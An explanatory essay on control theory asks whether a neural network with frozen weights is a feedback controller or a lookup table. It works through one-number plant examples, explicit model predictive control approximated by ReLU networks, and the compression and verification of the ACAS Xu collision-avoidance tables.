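# Whether a neural network with frozen weights exercises control, and how it differs from a lookup table

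## What control theory means by control, and two kinds of lookup table

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to make a system behave in a desired way by acting on it, usually using measurements taken along the way. Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots are common examples. Engineers now also train artificial neural networks to control systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs are good by some chosen measure. After training, the network's operators often freeze the weights, which means the network still produces outputs from new inputs but its weights no longer change.

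A frozen network may hold an aircraft on course through gusts that nobody predicted, even though its response to every possible input is fixed before it is switched on. (If the network picks its actions partly at random, the probabilities are fixed.) In principle, somebody could write all the responses down in a very long list. It sounds odd to say that a list controls an aircraft, but something has to produce the corrections that keep the aircraft on course.

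Much of the puzzle comes from treating three questions as one: whether the network's actions depend on what it currently observes, whether the rule for responding was worked out beforehand, and whether that rule covers situations nobody listed. The answers can differ even for controllers much simpler than a neural network.

### The parts of a control loop

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, introduces the vocabulary with a house heated by a gas furnace. The house and furnace together are the plant, the thing being controlled. A thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with the temperature the householder has chosen (the reference, or setpoint) and switches the furnace on or off. The thermostat contains both a sensor, which supplies the observation, and a controller, which is whatever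 chooses the actions applied to the plant. Heat leaking through the walls, at a rate that depends on the weather, is a disturbance, an influence on the plant that the controller did not cause.

The textbook groups the furnace with the plant rather than with the thermostat, because the furnace carries out actions but does not choose them. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Richard Marken similarly treats a living thing's muscles as part of the environment and its nervous system as the controller. By the same convention, if a neural network flies an aircraft, the network is the controller, and the engines and control surfaces are part of the plant.

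Suppose time runs in steps, numbered by t. Write u_t for the action at step t and y_t for the observation. The simplest way to act is to follow a schedule:

u_t = g(t)

This is open-loop control. The action depends on the clock and on nothing observed while acting. A lawn sprinkler on a timer works like this, and it waters the grass in the rain. The alternative is

u_t = π(y_t)

where π is a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions (control engineers more often call it a control law). If earlier actions and disturbances have affected the observation y_t, then this is closed-loop control, also called feedback control. The action changes the plant, the plant changes the next observation, and the next observation changes the next action.

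The condition on y_t matters because a controller can have a sensor and still be open-loop. For example, a heating system might read only an outdoor thermometer and burn more gas on colder days. Its actions depend on an observation, but they can't change the reading, and if somebody leaves a window open, the room gets cold. Franklin and colleagues class a controller as open-loop when it doesn't use a measurement of the output it is supposed to control, so this heater qualifies. Engineers call this kind of advance action feedforward. *Overview of the Field*, a chapter from a report on the discipline, describes feedforward as acting in open loop on the basis of plans, and adds that combining it with feedback often works better than using either alone.

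Franklin and colleagues calculate how much difference the feedback loop makes in a car's cruise control. At around 65 miles per hour, one degree of throttle changes the car's speed by 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade slows it by 5 mph. The open-loop controller sets the throttle, in degrees, to one tenth of the desired speed and leaves it there. With the desired speed set to 65 mph, the car does exactly 65 on a level road and 60 on the hill. The feedback controller reads the speedometer and sets the throttle to ten times the gap between the desired and measured speeds. The hill then slows the car by only 5/101 mph, or about 0.05 mph. However, even on a level road the car settles at 100/101 of the desired speed, about 64.4 mph, because this rule needs a small remaining gap to hold the throttle open. A feedback controller can also perform worse than an open-loop one. If it reacts too strongly,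 or in the wrong direction, its corrections increase the error, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound system squeals.

Textbooks differ slightly on whether open-loop control counts as control. Franklin and colleagues treat it as a kind of control. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, defines control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems, and feedback as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. Under the looser usage, a sprinkler timer controls the sprinkler and any network wired to a motor controls the motor, so a frozen network would trivially be able to exercise control. The more useful question is whether a frozen network can be the controller in a closed loop.

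### What freezing the weights fixes

Each cruise controller has a single constant, one tenth in the first and ten in the second, which stays fixed while the car is moving. So having fixed constants does not distinguish a controller that corrects errors from one that does not.

A plant even simpler than the car makes the point in full. Let its state be one number, x, which the controller would like to bring to 0 and can observe exactly, and let

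x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + d_t

so that each new value is the old one plus the controller's action plus whatever disturbance d_t happens to arrive. The feedback law is u = -0.5x: whatever the current value, take away half of it. Starting from 8 with no disturbances, the state runs 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on toward 0, and the actions are -4, -2, -1, -0.5. Now let a disturbance of +3.2 strike on the second step. The state runs 8, 4, 5.2, 2.6, 1.3 and again tends to 0. This time the actions are -4, -2, -2.6, -1.3.

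The law was the same in both runs, with the constant fixed at 0.5. From the law alone, one could calculate beforehand what the action at 5.2 would be, but not whether the state would reach 5.2. The same is true, on a larger scale, of a network with frozen weights. If θ stands for all the weights, the policy is u_t = π_θ(y_t), and freezing θ fixes the function π_θ. Which actions the network takes, and in what order, still depends on the observations it receives.

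Industrial controllers usually have fixed parameters too. Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide (2025) point out in *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* that a conventionally designed controller keeps its structure, coefficients and gains (the multipliers that set how strongly it reacts) fixed for as long as it operates. If fixed parameters disqualified a neural network from controlling anything, they would also disqualify most of the controllers engineers have built, including the household thermostat.

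A fixed law can still have memory. The thermostat turns the furnace off slightly above the setpoint and on slightly below it. Between those two temperatures, the same reading can occur with the furnace on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last, and the thermostat stores that as one bit.

A more useful kind of memory deals with persistent disturbances. Suppose a disturbance of +0.4 arrives at every step in the one-number plant. The law u = -0.5x no longer brings x to 0. Instead, x settles at 0.8, where the action of -0.4 balances the disturbance. The standard remedy is integral action, which adds up past errors and uses the sum to help set the action. Let z be the running total of past values of x, and change the law to u = -0.5x - 0.1z. The system now settles at x = 0 with z at 4, and the z term supplies the -0.4 that cancels the disturbance. The constants 0.5 and 0.1 stay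 fixed while z changes. *Overview of the Field* gives the example of cruise control, which came to market in 1958. The car slowed as it began to climb, and integral action then gradually removed the error. In a neural network, the counterpart of z is internal activity carried from one time step to the next, and a network built to carry it is called recurrent.

Adaptive control also adjusts the controller's parameters during operation. Landau, Lozano and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Control* (2011) that ordinary feedback handles disturbances to the controlled variable, such as a gust that changes an aircraft's heading. Adaptation is needed when a disturbance changes the parameters of the plant, as when a robot arm picks up a heavy load and responds differently to its motors. An adaptive control system measures the control loop's performance, compares it with the desired performance, and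 adjusts the controller to reduce the difference.

In the one-number plant, a change of the second kind would alter how strongly actions take effect. Suppose the plant becomes x_{t+1} = x_t + b·u_t, where b used to be 1. Under the fixed law, each step multiplies the state by 1 - 0.5b. When b is 1, the state halves every step. When b is 0.2, it shrinks by only a tenth per step, so control is slow but still works. When b is 5, the multiplier is -1.5, so the state changes sign at every step and grows. A controller that estimated b while running and reset its gain to 0.5/b would restore the halving.

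A fixed control law tolerates some changes in the plant and not others, and how many it tolerates depends partly on the designer. Landau and colleagues compared several controllers on a model plant whose natural frequency of oscillation dropped from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through the run. A conventional fixed controller designed for the original frequency did much worse after the change. A robust fixed controller, designed to cope with a whole family of plants, was slightly slower at the start but still performed acceptably after the change. Adding adaptation to the conventional controller restored its original performance after a delay, except for a high-frequency oscillation that needed further work. The robust controller had no such delay because it did not need to adapt. Good performance after a change in the plant therefore does not prove that the controller's parameters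 have been changing.

The line between memory and adaptation depends partly on how one classifies a system's quantities. Landau and colleagues note that one can treat the plant's unknown parameters as extra state variables. Similarly, the procedure that retunes an adaptive controller is usually fixed, so if one counts the adjustable gains as memory, one can describe the whole controller as a fixed law with memory. In a neural network the distinction is clearer, because the weights and the internal activity are separate sets of numbers, and freezing applies to the weights. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give the goal of adaptive control as the real-time control of uncertain systems through adaptation and learning. A frozen network does not learn by changing its weights, however it uses its memory.

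### Two things called a lookup table

People who doubt that a frozen network controls anything often call it "just a lookup table", a phrase that can refer to two quite different objects.

One kind of lookup table is a recorded action sequence, a list of actions indexed by time and played back regardless of what happens. A music box is a familiar example. In the notation above, this is u_t = g(t) with every value of g listed, so it is open-loop control by definition.

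The other is a tabular policy, a list of observations with an action for each. The controller makes an observation, finds the matching row and takes the action in that row. This is u_t = π(y_t), with each value of π written out. It closes the loop just as a formula would, because the row used depends on what the plant has been doing. Control engineers use similar tables. In gain scheduling, as Landau and colleagues describe it, a stored table gives the controller's settings for each set of operating conditions, and autopilots on commercial jets use one indexed by speed and altitude. These rows hold settings for a feedback law rather than actions, but they too are indexed by measurements. If nobody alters the table, the table and the feedback law together form one fixed policy whose observations include speed and altitude.

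A fair comparison needs all of these objects on the same plant. Take the one-number system again, starting at 8, with the disturbance of +3.2 on the second step. The feedback law is u = -0.5x. The recorded sequence comes from the law's undisturbed run: -4, -2, -1, -0.5 and so on, halving each time. The tabular policy lists the law's action for six states:

| Observed state | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
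|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | -4 | -2 | -1 | -0.5 | -0.25 | 0 |

There are two ways to read such a table when the state falls between the entries. One is to use the nearest entry. The other is to insist on an exact match and do nothing defined if there is none. The four controllers then produce the following states:

| Step | Feedback law | Recorded sequence | Table, nearest entry | Table, exact match only |
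|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 | no action listed |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 | |
| 5 | 0.65 | 3.45 | 0.7 | |
| 6 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 0.45 | |
| 7 | 0.16 | 3.26 | 0.2 | |
| Eventually | 0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | |

The recorded sequence ends 3.2 off target, exactly the size of the disturbance, because the recorded actions add up to -8, which cancels only the starting value. Any disturbance therefore stays in the total, whereas under the feedback law its effect halves at every step. Without the disturbance, the two controllers would have produced identical states and actions at every step, so an observer could not have told them apart.

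A better recording would not help. Someone who knew about the +3.2 push in advance could store -4, -2, -2.6, -1.3 and so on, and playing these back would bring the state to 0. The state would still reach 0 if the push came one step late, because in this plant the final state depends only on the total of the actions and pushes. But if the push never came, the state would end at -3.2, and if the push had the opposite sign, it would end at -6.4.

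The nearest-entry table does nearly as well as the formula it came from. At 5.2 the closest listed state is 4, so the action is -2, which is slightly too weak. At 3.2 the closest state is still 4, so the same action is slightly too strong, which is why the table is briefly closer to the target than the formula at step 4. The run stops at 0.2 because the closest entry is then 0, where the action is 0. A finer list near the target would shrink that leftover error. The table's six responses were all written in advance and no row lists the disturbance, but the controller still corrected most of it.

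The exact-match table fails at 5.2, even though all its entries are correct, because the push carried the plant to a state that was not on the list. It would have failed at 0.25 even in a calm run, since the law's path passes through infinitely many values and the list has six. A disturbance that can take any value in a continuous range will practically never land the plant exactly on a listed state, and feedback is wanted precisely where disturbances occur. So a feedback controller for such a plant needs some form of generalization, meaning a way to act well in situations absent from its list or its training data.

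Generalization can be as simple as using the nearest entry, rounding the sensor reading, or drawing a straight line between neighboring entries. In this example, the straight line gives -2.6 at 5.2 and reproduces the original law exactly between 0 and 8. Leite and colleagues describe a common engineering practice that works similarly. Engineers design several simple controllers, each for one region of operating conditions, then switch or interpolate between them according to the current state. A formula such as -0.5x covers every number at once. A neural network also fills the gaps, but training determines how, and nobody writes the rule out.

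The one exception is when the possible observations are few enough to list completely, because a table can then be closed-loop without generalizing. The thermostat comes close, since its cases are more or less just "too cold" and "too warm". But complete lists grow quickly, and a controller that distinguishes 100 levels in each of six measurements would need a trillion rows.

### The disturbance test

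A recording and a feedback law can look the same in a run without disturbances, so the obvious way to tell them apart is to disturb the plant and watch. William Powers, an American control theorist, turned this into a method for studying people and animals. His perceptual control theory models behavior as the work of many negative feedback loops, each of which acts to keep something the organism senses near a reference value. The last part of *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979), a series of articles for the computing magazine *BYTE*, is about looking for controlled variables. Powers argued there that an organism's behavior is some consequence of its muscular output acting together with disturbances it cannot predict, rather than the output itself. If the consequence comes out the same each time while the disturbances vary, the output must be varying to compensate.

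The test for the controlled variable follows from this. The experimenter guesses which quantity the system is controlling, calculates how far a given push would move it if nothing opposed the push, then applies the push and compares the result with the calculation. If the quantity moves about as far as calculated, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, or moves and then comes back, the experimenter checks whether the system's own actions account for the difference. A later overview, *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, 2011), identifies two independent variables in a feedback loop, the reference signal and the disturbance. All the other quantities depend on these two, so the disturbance is the natural one for an outsider to vary.

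His best-known demonstration uses two rubber bands knotted together. A volunteer holds one end and tries to keep the knot over a dot while the demonstrator moves the other end around. The volunteer's hand moves widely, but the knot hardly moves. Someone who recorded only the hand would struggle to tell what the volunteer was doing.

A marble in a bowl also rolls back when pushed, but nobody would say it controls its position. The experimenter therefore has to find out what opposes the push and, ideally, also block the system from sensing the quantity to see whether the opposition stops. The choice of quantity also matters. Franklin and colleagues retell a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated. Disturbance tests would have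 shown that he controlled the reading but not the temperature of the nitroglycerin.

The test clearly separates the controllers of the one-number plant when the push is +3.2. The feedback law undoes the whole push, the nearest-entry table undoes all but 0.2 of it, and the recording undoes none of it. The law and the table were both fixed in advance, but this does not affect the result. Whether a system that passes the test exercises "control" in a richer, philosophical sense is a separate dispute.

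The table fails, however, if the disturbance on the second step is -5 instead, which drops the state from 4 to -3. The feedback law responds with +1.5 and brings the state back through -1.5 and -0.75 toward 0. The recording keeps subtracting and ends at -5. The table has no negative entries, so it uses the nearest one, 0, where the listed action is 0, and the plant stays at -3 indefinitely. In one sense the table is still responding to what it observes, since it stops subtracting where the recording does not, but it does nothing to correct the error. Passing the disturbance test therefore only shows that a controller handles the disturbances that were tried. Beyond that range, the result with a frozen policy depends entirely on how the policy fills in the cases its makers never listed.

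## Aircraft collision avoidance: one policy held in a table and then in networks

Control engineers often store one policy in several forms, usually to save memory or computing time. This allows a comparison between a table and a neural network that hold the same, or nearly the same, policy. The match can be exact in model predictive control but is only approximate in aircraft collision avoidance, where the small differences matter.

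### Predictive control computed live, tabulated and copied

At each step, a model predictive controller measures the state, uses a mathematical model of the plant to calculate the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome over the next N steps, and applies only the first action. Each plan is in effect a short recorded action sequence, but the controller replaces it after one action with a plan based on a new measurement, so the loop stays closed.

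For a linear plant, x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, the best actions are usually those that minimize the sum of squared penalties on the predicted states and the actions, subject to limits on both. The best first action depends only on the current state, so an engineer can also compute it in advance for every state, a method called explicit model predictive control.

The one-number plant, x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the controller looks one step ahead and minimizes x_{t+1}² + u_t², which penalizes both distance from 0 and effort. The best action is then exactly -0.5x, the feedback law used earlier. Now suppose the actuator cannot push harder than 2 in either direction. The solution splits into three regions:

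| Current state | Action |
|---|---|
| below -4 | 2 |
| from -4 to 4 | -0.5x |
| above 4 | -2 |

An online controller repeats the minimization at every step, whereas an explicit one finds the row for the current state and applies its formula. Each row covers a whole region of states, so this table has no gaps, unlike the six-row table of single states. Within each region, the action is a constant plus fixed multiples of the state variables, which makes the law piecewise affine.

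The same law also fits in a very small neural network:

u = 2 - 0.5·max(0, x + 4) + 0.5·max(0, x - 4)

Each max(0, ...) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard artificial neuron that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The online calculation, the table and the network all give -2 at x = 5.2, and they agree at every other state, so no disturbance test could tell them apart.

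Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, prove that a network can match the table in the same way for any linear plant with quadratic penalties and linear limits. The proof writes the law for each action i as a difference of two convex piecewise affine functions, K_i(x) = γ_i(x) - η_i(x). A convex function's graph bends only upward. In the example above, γ is 2 + 0.5·max(0, x - 4) and η is 0.5·max(0, x + 4). A convex piecewise affine function with r regions is the largest of r affine functions, and a ReLU network with r layers of n_x + 1 neurons, where n_x is the number of state variables, can compute that maximum exactly.

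The theorem follows by putting the pieces together. After rescaling so that the states lie between 0 and 1 and the actions are positive, there exist weights θ for 2n_u networks such that, for each action i,

K_i(x) = N(x; θ_{γ,i}, n_x + 1, r_{γ,i}) - N(x; θ_{η,i}, n_x + 1, r_{η,i})

where N(x; θ, w, r) is the output of a ReLU network with weights θ, width w and depth r, and r_{γ,i} and r_{η,i} are the numbers of regions of the two convex functions. In words, two networks per action are enough, each slightly wider than the number of state variables and as deep as its convex function has regions.

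The theorem guarantees that weights exist that represent the law exactly, but training still has to find them. Karg and Lucia illustrate the theorem with an oscillator that has two state variables and one action, each limited to between -1 and 1. The explicit law has five regions, and the two convex functions have three each, so the theorem specifies two networks of width 3 and depth 3. They trained these on 1,000 randomly chosen states and stopped when the largest error fell below 0.001. They count the result as an exact representation, though strictly it is a very close fit.

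For larger problems they give up exactness to save memory. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the planning horizon and the number of limits, and the stored table grows with it. A deep network holds many regions cheaply, because each extra layer adds a fixed number of weights but can multiply the number of regions. Karg and Lucia tested this on two simulated plants, a pair of masses on springs and a pole balanced on a moving cart:

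| | Masses on springs | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|
| Regions in the exact law | 2,317 | 1,638 |
| Memory for the exact law | 691.9 kB | 444.7 kB |
| Memory for the deep network | 1.93 kB | 4.77 kB |
| Extra time the network took to settle the plant | 1.5% | 3.8% |

The network for the masses consists of only 247 numbers. On that task, a network of about the same size with a single hidden layer took 12.5% longer than the exact law, and a polynomial took 40.7% longer. The deep networks were slightly less reliable than the exact law, though. They kept the plant within its limits from 97.7% as many test starting points as the exact law did for the masses, and 95.1% as many for the pole.

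### The collision-avoidance table

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, is a family of systems that detect a possible collision and advise a maneuver. ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers produced a table first, and the networks came later as a way to shrink it. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes both.

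The part of the system under study gives one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Seven variables describe the situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The previous advisory is a small memory, like the thermostat's record of whether the furnace is on, and lets the system avoid changing its advice needlessly.

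The designers computed the table by dynamic programming, a method that scores each action by its immediate result plus the value of the situation it leads to. In its standard form the calculation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s' | s, a) · max Q(s', a')

where s is the current state, a the action, r the immediate reward or penalty, and P the probability of each next state s'. The sum runs over the possible next states and the maximum over the next actions a'. Here the penalties discourage both collisions and disruptive alerts. All the weighing of possible futures takes place in this calculation, before the aircraft leaves the ground. In flight, the system looks up the five scores for the current state and issues the advisory with the highest one. The loop is closed because a turn changes the distance and bearing that the system reads next.

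The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the grid reduced it by a factor of 180, which left 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. This still needed over 2 GB, and Julian and colleagues wanted something below about 120 MB that would run on existing certified avionics. Measured states rarely fall on a grid point, so the system uses the scores from the nearest one, as in the nearest-entry table for the one-number plant.

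They then trained a network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores. Ordinary training penalizes all errors in the scores alike, but the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. The researchers therefore added an extra penalty for scoring the table's best advisory too low or the others too high. With ordinary training, the network gave the same advisory as the table in 72 to 74% of the states where the table advised a turn. The extra penalty raised this to 90 to 94%.

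The finished network occupied 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size, and its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of the grid states. Decision trees of up to 100 MB differed from the table in more than 6%. But the 2.02% is an average over the whole grid, and the figures suggest that differences were more common for turn advisories.

### Two simulation tests

To see how the disagreements affected performance, Julian and colleagues first ran the table and the network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The network did better on all three measures. Replacing the table with it lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision from 1.546 to 1.272 per 10,000 encounters, the share of encounters with an alert from 55.5% to 53.1%, and the share with a reversal (the system telling an aircraft to turn one way and then the other) from 0.74% to 0.69%. However, the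 network took 50 times as long to compute each decision.

To recover the speed, they replaced the large network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs at a time. They also switched to an updated table, because the old one had produced too many split alerts, in which the system declares the encounter over and then has to alert again. The second comparison used 10 million encounters:

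| System | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| With one penalty taken out of the training data | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Final version | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first set of small networks had about 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty in the table that applied only when the aircraft were on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty made the scores jump at the edge of that region, and a network fits jumps badly because it is a continuous function. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it back to the network's output.

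A second cause was that the wider system adjusts the scores during operation, for instance to avoid ending a strong turn too early. The special training penalty had widened the gap between the network's best score and the rest, so these adjustments no longer changed its advice as they changed the table's. A network and a table can therefore hold the same choices and still respond differently when another part of the system modifies their scores. Training the network on the choices that remained after the adjustments reduced the problem.

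The final networks beat the table on every measure except reversals, which rose by about a sixth. Their advantage on near-collisions was tiny. If every encounter counted equally, the networks would have had about 1,451 near-collisions in 10 million encounters and the table about 1,472, a gap that chance could easily produce between two independent samples. Running both systems on the same encounters reduces that uncertainty, but the published comparison gives no error bars. The safest reading is that the final networks were about as good as the table at preventing near-collisions.

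The network sometimes gave better advice than the table it was trained to copy. Dynamic programming had optimized the table's scores only at the grid points, and the nearest-neighbor rule applied each point's scores to the whole cell around it. The table's advice can therefore change abruptly halfway between two points, even when nothing about the aircraft calls for a change. The network learned a smooth surface through the scores, which sometimes gave better estimates for the states in between. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision. In another, it avoided one by advising a turn in the opposite direction to the table.

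Smoother interpolation does not require a network, since drawing straight lines between the entries improved the one-number plant's table in the same way. Julian and colleagues compared their networks only with the nearest-neighbor version of the table, so their results are evidence for smoother interpolation in general rather than for neural networks in particular.

### Unsafe encounters in the closed loop

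Average results over millions of encounters can hide rare disasters, so researchers have also tried to prove that the networks have certain properties. Much of this work concerns open-loop properties, which are statements about a single use of the network. One example is that the network must command a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report of a contest between verification programs, still includes 186 such problems built from ten properties and 45 ACAS Xu networks.

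A network could satisfy all of these properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because none of them covers how an encounter develops over time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the whole control loop was safe. They studied an early set of 45 networks, slightly larger than the small ones in Julian and colleagues' comparison. They made the task as easy as they could by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each advisory at once, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flew in a straight line.

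They worked backward from every situation that counts as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have lost vertical separation. They divided these situations into 1,267,200 small groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads there, and repeated the step. If this led back to a state where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the search had found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a near-collision.

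Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before feeding it to the network, which made the number of cases finite. They point out that a network with rounded inputs "behaves like a large lookup table". An investigator can run it on each possible input and record the output without examining the network's internals. Bak and Tran in effect turned the networks, which Julian and colleagues had made from a table to save memory, back into a table to check them.

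The search usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute, and these encounters were still unsafe when replayed with unrounded inputs. In one, the aircraft began turning as soon as a much faster intruder came into range, but it was too slow to get out of the way. In a worse one, a faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path when the system ordered a turn back into that path.

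A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the bearing to the intruder passed from -180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

They could prove safety only under narrower conditions. With the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found none that could lead to a near-collision. This proof covers only the version with rounded inputs. They found another failure at 964.1 feet per second, this time in the original networks.

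Random testing would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions. A batch averaged about 17 near-collisions when the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their altitudes were converging. In 150 million random encounters with converging altitudes, the fastest aircraft to have a near-collision was flying at 343 feet per second, far below the 964.1 that the backward search found.

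Bak and Tran did not run the original table through the same analysis, so their result does not show that the compression caused the failures. The angle problem looks like a fault of the networks. The table might well fail in the slow-aircraft case too, since the intruder was too fast for a turn that began so late. The designers optimized the table for good results on average, which allows for some collisions.

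### Why a close copy can fail

A copy of a table can match it at every entry and still control the plant badly, partly because the plant's state is usually between entries. For example, a network could agree with the six-row table for the one-number plant at 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, but output +1 at 5.2 and push the state the wrong way. Checking the six entries would not reveal this error.

Small errors everywhere can also spoil the result. Let the copy's action be -0.5x + e(x), where e(x) is its error, so that x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + e(x_t). If the error never exceeds 0.1 in size, the state ends up within 0.2 of the target at 0. But suppose the error equals x for states within 0.1 of the target, and further out is 0.1 when x is positive and -0.1 when x is negative. Each step near the target then multiplies the state by 1.5, so the state moves away and settles at 0.2 or -0.2, even though the error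 is never larger than 0.1. Behavior near the target therefore depends on how steeply the error changes as well as how large it is.

*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) turns this into general conditions for ReLU networks that copy predictive control laws for linear plants. If the network's largest error is small enough, the plant reaches a neighborhood of the target. If the error's Lipschitz constant (the steepest rate at which it can change) is also small enough near the target, the plant converges to the target itself. The paper gives a method for computing both quantities exactly. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails them may still work well.

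A guarantee can also come from designing the original controller to tolerate its copy's mistakes. In October 2026, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, described a procedure for this that also applies to nonlinear plants. The designer first picks the largest error ε that the network may make, and treats that error as a disturbance to the controller's action. The predictive controller then plans within tighter limits than the real ones, which leaves room for the disturbance. The tightening allows for the fact that errors can build up along a prediction. After n steps, the predicted state may be off by as much as

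(L_x^n - 1)/(L_x - 1) · L_u · ε

where L_x and L_u bound how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the action. With L_x = 1.5, L_u = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound after ten steps is already about 1.13.

To keep the network within ε of the control law between training examples as well, Alsmeier and colleagues use bounds on how fast the law and the network can change. If the law changes by at most 0.5 per unit of state and the network by at most 0.6, then they differ by at most 0.11 within 0.1 of an example on which they agree. Spacing the examples closely enough therefore keeps the difference within ε throughout the gaps. The original controller's guarantees of stability and of staying within limits then also hold for the network, provided that the plant model and these bounds are correct. Feedback corrects the network's small errors as well as disturbances such as gusts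 and pushes.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compress the tables of two simplified open-source systems modeled on early ACAS X prototypes. They train networks on the full table, run them on every grid point, and store the correct answers wherever the networks are wrong. The system checks this list of exceptions first and uses a network only if the point isn't listed. With the better designs, the networks alone are correct on at least 97% of the points. Together, the networks and the list are almost a thousand times smaller than the full table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

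Such a system is part network and part table, and at the grid points it gives exactly the same advice as the original table. Christensen and colleagues describe their task as compression rather than generalization, and they train and test on the same complete data because there are no unseen cases. This match is not guaranteed between grid points unless the system rounds its inputs. If the original table would lead an aircraft into a collision from some grid state, the compressed version will too.

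### The present status of ACAS Xu

Julian and colleagues report that ACAS Xu flew successfully on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014. It now has an industry performance standard, DO-386. *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (sUAS News, 2021) presented this as the system's first such standard, covering both vertical and horizontal maneuvers. The avionics maker L3Harris (2021) advertised ACAS Xu capabilities on its existing T3CAS unit for larger military drones, but also described a military version as under development.

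Unmanned Airspace reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued two new equipment standards for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, effective from February 26, 2026. The chief executive of Reliable Robotics, which automates aircraft, said the standards include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu. The company's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* describes flight tests it carried out for the FAA, but those used the logic of a sister system, ACAS Xr.

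The networks have developed separately, mostly in research. Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics unprecedented, and eight years later Christensen and colleagues were still working out how such a system could satisfy the European regulator. They also say the ACAS Xu logic needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while recent flight management computers have 512 MB. That claim is hard to reconcile with L3Harris's brochure, unless the company's product stores the logic more compactly.

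### A controller made of small tables

Tables can also stand in for a network. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) describes controllers for simulated robots in which each neuron is a lookup table. The controller compares each sensor reading with 63 thresholds to produce a string of ones and zeros. Each of the 1,024 tables in the first layer takes six of these bits and has a row for each of their 64 possible combinations, with a one or a zero as the output. A second layer of similar tables takes the first layer's outputs. The controller then counts the ones in each group of final outputs and converts each count into a motor command.

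Kresse and Lampert trained both the contents of the tables and the wiring between them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training favors those that earn more reward. They compared the results with conventional networks on five standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator:

| Simulated robot | Median reward, conventional network | Median reward, small tables |
|---|---|---|
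| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |

Table-based controllers and conventional networks perform about equally well on four tasks. On HalfCheetah, the table-based controller runs more slowly. When Kresse and Lampert enlarged that controller to 16,384 tables per layer and used 255 thresholds, its median reward rose above 10,300, which suggests that the smaller version lacked capacity. The table-based controllers also tolerated noisy sensor readings about as well as the conventional networks, except for the smallest table-based controllers on the humanoid.

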